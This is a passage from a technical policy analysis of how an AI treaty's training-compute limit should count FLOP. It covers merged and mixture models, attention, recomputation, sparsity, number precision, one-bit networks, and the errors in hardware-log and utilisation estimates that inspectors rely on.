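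The case for the largest-component rule assumes that merging adds little capability for the compute used. For mixtures, the best evidence suggests otherwise. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then trained copies on separate datasets of 50 billion tokens each and joined them as a mixture. In a test with four experts, the mixture scored 47.8 on average. A mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Compute used in separate branches was therefore worth about as much as compute used in one joint run, so counting it in full does not overstate the mixture's capability.

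The comparison has limits. At equal compute, the joint model was trained on only half as much data, and the margin of 1.5 points comes from tests with 100 questions per subtask. Each branch also received only a twentieth as many tokens as the base, whereas each branch in the three-branch case uses an eighth of the base's compute. But Morrison's team found something similar with a different method. Its mixture scored 49.1, while retraining a single model on all the subjects gave 47.8 or 50.5, depending on how many stages of training the team repeated. The team did not match the compute in those runs.

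Erben and colleagues are still right that these mixtures mainly collect abilities that already existed in separate models. In the larger version of FlexOlmo, with eight experts, the base model scored 42.4 on average, every specialist scored less, and the mixture scored 52.4. But the mixture did not beat its best component by more than four points in any category, and it was slightly worse than the specialist in mathematics and code. The mixture built by Morrison and colleagues scored 56.2 in mathematics, compared with 55.8 for its mathematics expert.

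This would justify the largest-component rule if the treaty were concerned only with a model's most dangerous skill. But a compute limit counts every operation in an ordinary run, even if the developer gains breadth more than depth, as when training one model on mathematics, code and biology in turn. The shared-once rule counts 1.1×10^24 FLOP for the three branches, the same as for one model trained on the same data in sequence.

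For averaged models, adding does overstate the gain, and increasingly so as their number grows. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They found that the expected prediction error follows

L = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where k is the number of specialists in the average, L∞ is the error that remains however many are added, A is the size of the possible improvement, and b is a small correction. If b is close to zero, the second specialist removes A/2 of the error and the ninth only A/72, so the ninth is worth one thirty-sixth as much as the second for the same compute. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that nine did, and six gave about 90%. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner, at around three specialists on the two Llama models they tested.

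The overstatement may matter less than it seems, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each specialist on at most 82,000 examples, so even nine would add little to the base's total. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) found that larger models merge more easily, and that merging large versions of Google's PaLM 2 produced models almost as good as the specialists that went into them. A treaty could discount the later specialists, but the discount would depend on the merging method and on developers' own measurements. Applying the shared-once rule to averages too is simpler, and it errs on the side of caution.

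All of these experiments merged descendants of a single base model, so they provide little evidence about mixtures of models with entirely separate pre-training. Those mixtures are where the largest-component rule would leave the most compute uncounted. Ten such models, each just under the limit, would have used nearly 10^25 FLOP in total. Until someone measures how much capability that combined compute adds, a prohibition should count all of it.

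Ensembles are harder to fit into any rule. An ensemble of the FlexOlmo models that used the best two for each question scored 47.6, improving on the base model by about half as much as the mixture did, without changing any parameters. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute used to train its members. A treaty probably has to accept this, since anyone who puts a question to three chatbots and keeps the best answer has made an ensemble.

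### Lawful components from several states

Shi and colleagues designed their method for organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation downloads the public base, trains its own expert whenever it likes and hands over only the finished weights. Laboratories in three states could each train one expert for the three-branch model, using 10^23 FLOP and truthfully declaring a total of 9×10^23, including the base. A laboratory in a fourth state would then join the experts into a model with a total of 1.1×10^24 FLOP. Every log would be accurate, and no run would have exceeded the limit.

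Under a treaty worded like the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose limits apply to training runs, nobody may have breached anything. The three laboratories each did a run exactly at the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. The fourth laboratory copied weights into a new arrangement, which is arguably not training because it optimises no parameters. It might also train the router, but Shi and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens for that. For a model the size of the one in the example run, this would take roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the draft requires approval.

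EU law largely avoids the problem because its duties fall on whoever places the model on the European market, wherever that company is based. If several organisations build a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, and sometimes the consortium itself. The Commission's one-third test for modified models is less helpful here, because the result depends on which model counts as the original. If it is the base, the three branches add 3×10^23 FLOP, more than a third of the base's 8×10^23, and the laboratory that merges them could become a provider. If it is one of the branches, the other two add only 2×10^23, less than a third of that branch's 9×10^23, and the laboratory would not become a provider. A treaty could not make its duties depend on a sale, because a state might build the model for its own use.

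The party that merges the models is the obvious one to hold responsible, since it alone decides to create a model over the limit. The treaty would then have to forbid creating such a model by any means, not just training one. That rule would be legally clear but difficult to enforce, because the merge can be done on one machine and leaves almost no trace in a data centre's logs. If the expert models are public, anyone can do it.

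The treaty should therefore also cover laboratories that train components under a common plan. Casper and colleagues count formal partners as a single developer, which would bring the partners' joint total to 1.1×10^24. A secret plan is harder to prove, but the training technique offers some evidence. In FlexOlmo, each laboratory trains its expert beside a frozen copy of the same public expert, so that all the experts learn to work with it. A stripped-down version without this step scored 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full method. An inspector who finds this arrangement in a training plan has good reason to ask what the expert is for. A laboratory that merely fine-tuned a popular base model should not be liable if a stranger later merges its work.

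Inspectors could prevent the breach if every application for approval named the base model and any partners, and the states shared a register of these applications. They would then see that the first two branches bring the joint total to exactly 10^24 and could refuse the third. The state whose laboratory applied last would be denied a run identical to the two its partners had already completed, so the parties would need to agree in advance how partners divide the compute remaining under the limit.

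## What counts as one operation

Once the parties agree which training belongs to a model, they still have to convert it into a number of operations. The usual formula, 6PD, gives 9.6×10^23 FLOP for the example run. This is an approximation, and some of the details it leaves out change the count by more than the 4% gap between the run and the limit.

### Where the six comes from

A language model does nearly all its arithmetic by multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. A table that turns three numbers into two has six parameters, one for each pair of input and output. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running total for its output. That takes six multiplications and six additions, or two operations per parameter.

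The backward pass uses the table twice. The computer first works out how much each input contributed to the error, so that it can correct the previous layer. It does this by multiplying each parameter by the error at its output and adding up the products, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works out the correction to each parameter by multiplying the parameter's input by the error at its output, and adds the result to the corrections from other tokens, which takes another two. Including the forward pass, the small table therefore needs 36 operations per token, or six per parameter, so training P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations.

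The European Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) for this formula. Recent work still uses the same reasoning. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives the factor of six this way, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also assumes that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass.

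The factor of six depends on a convention. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and counting the pair as one operation would halve the example run to 4.8×10^23. A treaty should specify that the pair counts as two. It should also avoid the wording of the AI Act, which defines a floating-point operation in Article 3(67) as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). An assignment stores a value, so on a literal reading every number a chip writes to memory would count, although the Commission's own formula doesn't count assignments.

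### Which parameters belong in P

Kaplan and colleagues don't count the parameters in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, because leaving them out gave cleaner scaling laws. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. Suppose the example model's 20 billion parameters exclude two such tables, each with 128,000 tokens and 6,144 numbers per token. Together, the tables add about 1.57 billion parameters. The Commission's formula then gives 1.04×10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit, while Kaplan and colleagues' formula still gives 9.6×10^23.

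Neither figure is quite right, because the computer only looks up a row in the input table but multiplies by every parameter in the output table to score each possible next token. Counting the output table but not the input table gives 9.98×10^23 operations, just under the limit.

6PD also omits smaller items, such as normalisation, which keeps the numbers within a convenient range. The Frontier Model Forum proposes a 5% allowance for approximations. This can cover both normalisation and the token tables, so a developer could leave out the output table here.

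### Attention over long texts

The largest omission from 6PD is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text to determine which ones matter for its prediction. 6PD misses these comparisons because they multiply tokens by tokens rather than by parameters. The number of comparisons grows with the length of the text.

*CWM* counts an extra 6SdL operations per token for attention, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and L is the number of layers. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the layers have about 12Ld² parameters, so attention increases the 6PD total by a fraction S/(12d). If the example model has 44 layers and a width of 6,144, its layers have about 20 billion parameters. With texts of 3,072 tokens, attention would add one twenty-fourth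 and bring the run almost exactly to 10^24 operations. With texts of 8,192 tokens, it would add 11%, for a total of 1.07×10^24.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real example of the effect. Erben and colleagues compare the simple 6PD estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP with a detailed estimate of 4.06×10^25, which is about 7% higher. Most of the model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. Adding the same 7% to the example run would bring it to 1.03×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues call the discrepancy small and recommend using 6PD unless the result differs significantly from the hardware estimate. That advice is reasonable for a reporting threshold but not for a ban.

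Even the detailed formula leaves room for dispute over which comparisons between tokens count. A language model reads from left to right, so each token may use only the tokens before it, and about half of the possible comparisons are irrelevant. *CWM* counts only the relevant half. Some software skips the other half, while simpler software calculates it and discards the results, which doubles the attention term from 6SdL to 12SdL. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the example run would total 9.87×10^23 operations if only the relevant half counts and 1.01×10^24 if every comparison does. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) also arrives at 6SdL, but by counting one of attention's two multiplications in full instead of half of both. A treaty that copied the formula without its derivation would not settle which comparisons count.

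A strict limit makes the error from leaving out attention worse because it pushes developers toward smaller models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula in which attention's share of compute falls with the cube root of the number of parameters, for models that keep the same proportions as they grow. The error would therefore be twice as large for a model with an eighth as many parameters.

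The Commission limits 6PD to "large" models, but its test for size appears to be mistaken. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the compute used by attention when the model's width is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. The Commission instead compares the text length with the number of parameters. The example model would count as large under the Commission's test even with texts of a billion tokens, but it would fail the original test at 131,072 tokens, where attention would take 1.8 times the compute that 6PD gives.

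A treaty can settle most of this by adding the attention term to its formula and requiring developers to declare the width, the number of layers and the text lengths. It must also specify how to average the lengths. If a dataset has 99 texts of 1,000 tokens and one of 100,000, the average length is about 2,000 tokens when each text counts equally, but about 51,000 when each text is weighted by its number of tokens. S should be the weighted average, because the attention term counts operations per token.

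### Recomputing to save memory

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard them and recalculate them later. In the fullest version, described in NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, the software keeps only the input to each layer and runs the whole layer forward a second time. This adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the count from 6PD to 8PD and brings the example run to 1.28×10^24 FLOP.

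Developers can also recompute only some layers, or only chosen parts of each layer, which NVIDIA's *Activation Recompute* calls selective recomputation. If recomputation counted, the developer of the 44-layer example model could recompute five layers and finish training at 9.96×10^23 operations. Recomputing a sixth layer would raise the total to 1.004×10^24 and breach the threshold.

The Commission and the Forum both exclude recomputation. The Forum argues that the extra operations only replace memory and do not make the model more capable. This argument is stronger here than for failed experiments or synthetic data, because recomputation reproduces values the computer had already calculated. Counting recomputation could also put a state whose chips have little memory in breach for training the same model its rival trained lawfully.

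However, the chips do perform the recomputed operations. The draft by Scher and colleagues measures the operations done, and Casper and colleagues would count the compute a developer actually uses, so both seem to include recomputation. Excluding it could also help a developer hide the training of a second model, using as much as 3.2×10^23 FLOP if inspectors accept that this amount in the hardware logs was recomputation. Inspectors could check the claim by rerunning a few training steps from a saved checkpoint and measuring the extra work. With that check, excluding recomputation is the fairer rule.

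### Parameters that do less work

In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the model's parallel blocks. Suppose a version of the example model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 20 billion for each token. Its training compute is 9.6×10^23 FLOP if P includes only the active parameters and 5.76×10^24 FLOP if P includes all of them.

Erben and colleagues count only active parameters. The Commission defines P as all parameters, but it offers the formula 6PD only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, its general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which also leaves out inactive experts.

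Multiplying by the full 120 billion parameters would count operations that never happened, and the result would not match any hardware log. The argument for counting them all is that the idle parameters are useful, since developers build these models because a large stock of experts makes a model more capable than a dense one with the same active parameters. Treaty drafters concerned about this advantage should cap total parameters separately.

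Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter, and their formula for models with frozen parameters is (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. They use "active" for the parameters being trained, but in a mixture of experts the word means the parameters a token uses, so a treaty would need a different term for each.

Four operations is also too many for some frozen parameters. If a developer freezes the layers nearest the input and trains only the later ones, the computer does not need to carry the error back through the frozen layers, so each of their parameters takes only two operations. Suppose a developer freezes half of the example model and trains the other half on a trillion tokens. The update takes 10^23 FLOP if the frozen half is nearest the output, and 8×10^22 if it is nearest the input. The ordinary formula would give 1.2×10^23, which would breach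 the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Structured sparsity raises a similar question. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two of every four parameters are zero, and suitable chips can skip them. Erben and colleagues count only the non-zero parameters, which would halve the example run to 4.8×10^23. But that assumes the chips skip the zeros in all three multiplications, one forward and two backward. If they skip them only in the forward pass, the run takes 5PD, or 8×10^23. On chips that cannot skip them, it still takes 9.6×10^23, and Casper and colleagues would count every multiplication by zero. A developer claiming the lower figure should have to show in which multiplications its chips skipped the zeros.

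### Number precision as a choice of unit

Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less exact, but each halving typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the public industry standard and 8-bit training as promising.

The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If the number of operations predicts capability and their precision hardly affects it, a limit meant to restrain capability should count operations.

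American export controls measure chips in a different unit, peak speed multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, has the same rating in both formats. This suits a rule about hardware, because a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its speed in another format.

The table applies both units to the example run, with the weighted total expressed in 16-bit operations.

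| Number format | Every operation equal | Weighted by bits | Operations allowed by a weighted limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 9.6×10^23 | 1.92×10^24 | 5×10^23 |
| 16-bit | 9.6×10^23 | 9.6×10^23 | 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 9.6×10^23 | 4.8×10^23 | 2×10^24 |
| 4-bit | 9.6×10^23 | 2.4×10^23 | 4×10^24 |

Neither unit is more accurate, but a limit that weights operations by bit width would let a developer train on twice as much data by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If 4-bit training proves nearly as effective per operation, the limit would loosen by another factor of two. Counting all operations equally avoids this. However, at some point a very coarse operation must contribute less than a precise one, so an equal count will overstate what the run achieved, which for a prohibition errs on the side of caution.

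Even when operations at every precision count equally, using lower precision can shorten a training run and give inspectors less time to notice it. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 16-bit operations a second would finish the example run in about 28 days at 40% utilisation. At the same utilisation, they would need 14 days with 8-bit numbers and seven with 4-bit numbers. A treaty could therefore use the equal count for training runs and the weighted count for its register of chips.

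A treaty should also count integer operations the same way as floating-point operations. The AI Act defines only floating-point operations, so a provider that trained a model mostly with integer arithmetic could claim to have used very little compute. The Commission tells providers to ignore "floating-point precision" but does not mention integers. The Forum and California's SB 53 count both.

### The 0.16 coefficient for one-bit networks

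Counting all operations equally is hardest when parameters are a single bit each. *BitNet* (Wang, Ma et al., 2023) describes a language model in which most parameters are either +1 or −1 in the forward pass. Multiplying by such a parameter means adding or subtracting the input, so that pass avoids nearly all multiplications.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6PD could fall as low as 0.16 for large models of this kind. They used the BitNet paper's energy estimates for a model with 30 billion parameters. The ordinary 16-bit version used 7.66 joules to process 512 tokens and BitNet used 0.20, about 38 times less. (They give the unit as picojoules, but this does not affect the ratio.) Dividing 6 by 38 gives 0.16.

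The result measures energy and provides little information about the number of operations. BitNet still performs the additions, but they use less energy. In the paper's energy model for recent chips, an 8-bit integer addition takes 0.007 picojoules and a 16-bit floating-point addition takes 0.16. The coefficient also changes with the manufacturing process, although BitNet's arithmetic stays the same. The same table gives coefficients of 0.16 for chips made with a 7-nanometre process and 0.19 for those made with an older 45-nanometre process. For a smaller BitNet model, they are 0.21 and 0.25. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reports a saving of 71.4 times for a later variant, which would lower the coefficient to 0.08.

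The energy figures also cover only running a finished model, while the 6 in 6PD includes the backward pass. During training, BitNet keeps a high-precision copy of each parameter and calculates corrections in high precision. At best, the forward pass and the step that carries the error back each take one addition per parameter instead of two operations. Calculating the correction still takes two, so the coefficient is about 4, or 6 if the chips perform ordinary multiplications anyway. The example run would then take between 6.4×10^23 and 9.6×10^23 FLOP, compared with 2.6×10^22 using the coefficient of 0.16.

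Wang, Ma and colleagues say that FLOP estimates do not apply to one-bit models, which mostly use integer arithmetic. They compare models by the energy needed to run them and do not claim to have counted operations. Erben and colleagues also advise regulators to calculate the operations actually performed. That is the right rule, but their own coefficient is inconsistent with it.

The error could already decide whether a run needs approval. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and reports its efficiency as estimated energy. With a coefficient between 4 and 6, training the model took 3.2×10^22 to 4.8×10^22 operations, above the 10^22 at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval. With a coefficient of 0.16, the total would be 1.3×10^21, and the developer could train the model without reporting it.

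## Errors in hardware logs and utilisation estimates

If the developer keeps the model's design and dataset secret, an inspector can instead estimate training compute from the hardware as C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation.

Suppose the example run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 13.7 days, at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second each. The estimate would be 9.6×10^23 FLOP, the same as 6PD gives. It would be 8.4×10^23 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 1.08×10^24 at 45%, reaching the limit of 10^24 at 41.7%.

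### Where each number comes from

The number of chips comes from the job scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, or from a cloud provider's bill. A bill covers every chip the developer reserved, including failed chips and idle spares. If 64 of the 2,048 chips did no training, counting all 2,048 would overstate the total by 3.2%, which is most of the example run's margin.

The scheduler also records when a job starts and stops, so errors in L mostly come from pairing it with the wrong U. Some logs average utilisation only over the hours when training was running, while others include stoppages. Suppose the example run took 13.7 days of training and faults stopped it for another 1.5 days. Using the full 15.2 days with a 40% utilisation that covers only training hours gives an estimate of 1.06×10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. If the developer instead leaves the stoppages out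 of L when U already accounts for them, the estimate is about 10% too low.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues. They would therefore let developers submit averages for the whole run instead of a log for each chip. Averages can give the wrong total when the number of chips and their utilisation change together. If a job spends half its time on 2,048 chips at 40% utilisation and half on 1,024 chips at 50%, the averages are 1,536 chips and 45%, and multiplying them overstates total compute by 3.8%. The European Commission's method works better in such cases. It applies the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and adds up the results.

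Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but it is easy to pick the wrong figure. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, derives the H100's peak from its design. The chip has 132 processing blocks that can each perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and the units that multiply matrices run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 989 trillion operations per second. Other parts of the chip can run at 1.98 billion cycles per second, and using that clock speed by mistake would raise the estimate for the example run to 1.04×10^24 FLOP. The peak for 8-bit numbers is 1,978 trillion operations per second, so using it for this 16-bit run would double the estimate to 1.92×10^24 FLOP.

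Many runs use more than one number format. If half the operations are 16-bit and half are 8-bit, the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half, so the average speed must give more weight to the slower format. Pedersen and colleagues use a harmonic mean weighted by operations, which gives an effective peak of 1,319 trillion operations per second. The simple average of 1,484 trillion would be 12.5% too high.

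For clusters with several types of chip, the Commission averages the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The result is accurate if all the types run for the same time at the same utilisation. Suppose half the chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation and half are A100s, which have a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, running at 50%. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation of 45% overstates the total by 6%, because the faster chips had the lower utilisation. Calculating the total for each type separately avoids this error.

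The hardest case is a chip that runs two programs at once, because current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately. If the programs use different number formats, Erben and colleagues would apply the peak speed of the smallest format to both, which they accept may overestimate the total. For the example run, an 8-bit chatbot on the same chips would double the estimate. An overestimate does little harm if it leads to a notification, but under a prohibition it could lead to a false accusation. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring developers to run nothing else on the chips during any training close to the limit.

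### Three meanings of utilisation

Bills and data sheets give an inspector some evidence for the first three terms, but usually only the developer's training log shows U. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. For the chips in the example, that range gives a total between 4.8×10^23 and 1.44×10^24 FLOP, so an inspector who assumes a typical value cannot tell which side of the limit a run is on.

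The Commission itself assumes a utilisation figure in its worked cases, one of which is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. A rounded peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% give a total of 1.08×10^23 FLOP. The Commission rounds this to 10^23, exactly its threshold for a general-purpose model. At 46% utilisation, the model would be below that threshold. The approximation is harmless in an illustration, but the same 50% would put the example run at 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

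The "GPU utilisation" shown by monitoring tools is usually the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip counts as busy even while its arithmetic units wait for data from memory. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), this figure can stay high while the share of peak speed falls. If an inspector used a displayed figure of 98% as U for the example run, the estimate would be 2.35×10^24 FLOP.

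Engineers use two other measures for the share of peak speed. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (N × H).

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all the operations the chips performed, including recomputed ones. Full recomputation raises the count from 6PD to 8PD, so a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40% corresponds to an HFU of 53%. A treaty has to name the measure that matches the operations it counts, because a developer and an inspector could both report "utilisation" correctly and differ by a third.

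MFU is also weak evidence because it is calculated from the developer's own count of tokens per second. Multiplying that rate by the duration L gives D, the total number of tokens. If the developer assumes six operations per parameter per token, N and H cancel out and N·L·H·MFU is exactly 6PD. The hardware estimate then repeats the architecture estimate, and a false token count affects both equally. For example, a developer whose true MFU was 40% could declare half its tokens and report 20%, which is still within the usual range.

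Counters built into the chips measure utilisation without relying on the model's formula. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units were active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. If the units are active in 45% of cycles and the clock averages 1.65 billion cycles a second against a maximum of 1.83 billion, utilisation is 40.6%. The result is closer to HFU than to MFU because the counters include every matrix operation the chip performs.

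Across 608 training jobs at a commercial cluster, utilisation measured by hardware counters averaged 25.0%, and the MFU that developers had calculated by formula averaged 25.1%. For individual jobs, however, the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. In one job on 288 chips, the formula gave 54.27% and the counters gave 25.58%. The formula did not account for the model compressing its data before passing them to its experts, which roughly tripled the operation count. Correcting this lowered the MFU to 18.45%, more than a quarter below the counter reading.

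Any estimate based on a formula is thus suspect when the design is unusual. An assumed utilisation is no more reliable, because ordinary mistakes can greatly change the true value. In another case that Pedersen and colleagues describe, someone had left a debugging option on in a job on 256 chips, and the matrix units sat idle for most of each training step. Removing the option raised utilisation 2.5-fold on the same machines.

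The table shows how the mistakes would change the estimate for the example run.

| Mistake | Estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6×10^23 |
| Utilisation taken as 35% | 8.4×10^23 |
| Faster clock used for the peak speed | 1.04×10^24 |
| Stoppages of 1.5 days counted as training | 1.06×10^24 |
| Utilisation taken as 45% | 1.08×10^24 |
| Utilisation taken as 50%, as in the Commission's worked cases | 1.20×10^24 |
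| Peak speed for 8-bit numbers | 1.92×10^24 |
| "GPU utilisation" of 98% from a monitoring tool | 2.35×10^24 |

### How the errors combine

When the four terms have small, independent errors, the relative errors combine as follows:

(δC/C)² = (δN/N)² + (δL/L)² + (δH/H)² + (δU/U)²,

where δ is the typical size of each error. Suppose an inspector knows N and L to within 1%, H exactly, and U as 40% give or take two percentage points, a relative error of 5%. The error in the total is then 5.2%. Halving the errors in N and L would reduce it only to 5.05%, while halving the error in U would reduce it to 2.9%. More precise records of chips and hours are therefore of little use until someone measures utilisation better.

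The formula doesn't apply when one mistake affects several terms, such as a disagreement over whether stoppages belong in L or U. In the worst case the relative errors add up, which would give 7% here.

The error in U has a random part and a shared part. Suppose the reading for each chip is off by about 10%, some too high and some too low. Averaged over n chips, random errors shrink by the square root of n, so with 2,048 chips only about 0.2% remains. But if every reading is also 5% too high for the same reason, the average is still 5% too high. With s for the random error of one reading and b for the shared bias, the relative error in the average is

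(δU/U)² = s²/n + b².

Adding more chips reduces only the first term.

Pedersen and colleagues found both kinds of error. The clock speed of an H100 under constant load varied between about 1.2 and 1.56 billion cycles a second, and each reading captures only a single moment, which introduces random error. On a newer chip with a utilisation of around 55%, taking readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes brought the uncertainty below 0.22 percentage points. Over 13.7 days, it would fall almost to zero.

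The shared error comes from the way chips multiply matrices. They divide each matrix into tiles of fixed size, fill any incomplete tile with zeros and process the whole tile. For large matrices, this padding added 2 to 3% on average when the dimensions suited the tiles and about 5% when they did not, with a maximum of around 12%. All the chips in a run perform the same padded multiplications, so averaging across chips does not remove the error. With 5% padding, the counters would show 1.01×10^24 for the example run.

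An inspector who knows the shapes of the matrices can correct for padding. In tests of single 16-bit multiplications on the H100, this correction reduced the average error from 1.9 percentage points to 0.06, far less than the example run's margin. On the newer GB200, an error of about one percentage point remained, which is 2.5% of the total compute at 40% utilisation. The counters can therefore be accurate enough for a run close to a limit, at least when the inspector knows what the chips were calculating. However, a training run is more complicated than a single multiplication, and the matrix shapes would show the inspector part of the model's design.

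### Estimates for 23 models

Erben and colleagues derived their 20% cut-off from the average factor of 1.4 between the two methods. That average comes from 23 models in Epoch AI's records whose developers disclosed enough to calculate both estimates. The standard deviation was 0.68, and the R², which measures how well one set of estimates predicts the other, was 0.897, where 1 is a perfect fit. This R² shows that both methods usually give higher estimates for large runs than for small ones, but it doesn't show that either is accurate for a single run.

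An error by a factor of 1.4 would put the example run anywhere between 6.9×10^23 and 1.34×10^24 FLOP. The reported standard deviation of 0.68 suggests that the error was much larger for some models. If each ratio divides the higher estimate by the lower, none can be less than 1. Ratios between 1 and 2 that average 1.4 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so at least one pair of estimates must have been more than a factor of two apart.

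This contradicts a 2022 finding by Epoch AI researchers, which Erben and colleagues also cite, that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. That still seems a fair rule of thumb for a typical model, but a treaty should allow for larger honest differences.

The comparison probably exaggerates the error an inspector would face, because it relies on what developers chose to publish. Outsiders often have to use rounded chip-hours and guess the utilisation. An inspector with complete logs could make much more accurate estimates, but nobody appears to have published a comparison based on such logs for a similar set of models.

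### Whether to require both estimates and average them

Requiring both estimates is worthwhile if each has its own evidence. A developer who leaves a stage of training out of the architecture estimate would also have to remove it from the chip logs, and the inspector could ask about any gap. But Erben and colleagues name model FLOP utilisation (MFU) as the utilisation that developers should report. MFU is calculated from the architecture estimate, so the two estimates would agree automatically. A treaty should instead require the raw chip-counter readings and a hardware estimate based on them.

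Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot reliably expose fraud, because the provider supplies all the information. They suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. That may be reasonable for a reporting rule, but a developer who had used nine times the limit could declare a run just below it without attracting attention.

Averaging the estimates, as Erben and colleagues also propose, is much harder to defend. When the estimates are a factor of 1.4 apart, the geometric mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each, but it may be further than that from the true total. Suppose the architecture estimate of 9.6×10^23 is correct and a poor guess at utilisation gives a hardware estimate of 1.34×10^24. The geometric mean is 1.14×10^24 and the harmonic mean is 1.12×10^24. Using either mean would put a lawful run over the treaty threshold, even though the architecture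 estimate was accurate.

Another flaw of the harmonic mean, which is 2AB/(A + B) for estimates A and B, is that it is always less than twice the lower estimate, however high the other one is. A developer with an architecture estimate of 4.9×10^23 would therefore stay under the limit whatever the chip logs showed. If the hardware estimate were 3×10^24, the harmonic mean would be 8.4×10^23, while the geometric mean would be 1.21×10^24. The two estimates would differ by only a factor of six, which would not trigger the test for non-compliance either.

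The two estimates also measure different things if the hardware estimate includes padding, recomputation and repeated steps, so their average would match neither definition. It would be better for the treaty to set one definition for the legal total and require the developer to explain the difference between the estimates item by item. If the chips performed 1.2×10^24 operations and the developer declared 9.6×10^23, the developer would have to account for the other 2.4×10^23, and the inspector could check the largest items. If the explanation fell short, the parties would at least know how many operations were still in dispute.

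### What independent records could settle

A cloud provider's bill is good evidence for N and L, because the provider has its own reasons to record them correctly. It doesn't show the number format or the utilisation, so Erben and colleagues treat cloud records as an upper bound. This bound can show that a small run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, since fewer than 140,000 hours on an H100 cannot reach that total even at the 8-bit peak. It cannot show this for the example run, which took about 673,000 chip-hours, or 2.4×10^24 FLOP at full 16-bit speed.

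Some developers own their data centres and receive no outside bill, while others rent from several providers. Adding up records from different providers is awkward because large companies and cloud providers each use their own tracking tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting.

A power meter gives evidence of how much work the chips did, because every operation uses energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, although inspectors might need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Metering each chip precisely could mean altering the servers to fit thousands of devices between the chips and their power supplies. Even then, inspectors could not convert the readings into FLOP without knowing how much energy each operation uses.

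That conversion is too uncertain for a run close to a limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter alone only weakly limits the possible total, and that further checks, such as re-running the declared work, at best reduce the gap to about 6% of the machines' capacity. For the example's chips, 6% of capacity is 1.4×10^23 FLOP, more than three times the run's margin.

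Power records may be more useful for showing that training took place at all, because the chips' power draw rises and falls with each training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to recognise this pattern, though its evidence comes from simulated data. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and classified power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities. Five of the proposals include power monitoring, five include reports of compute use, and four include checks built into the chips.

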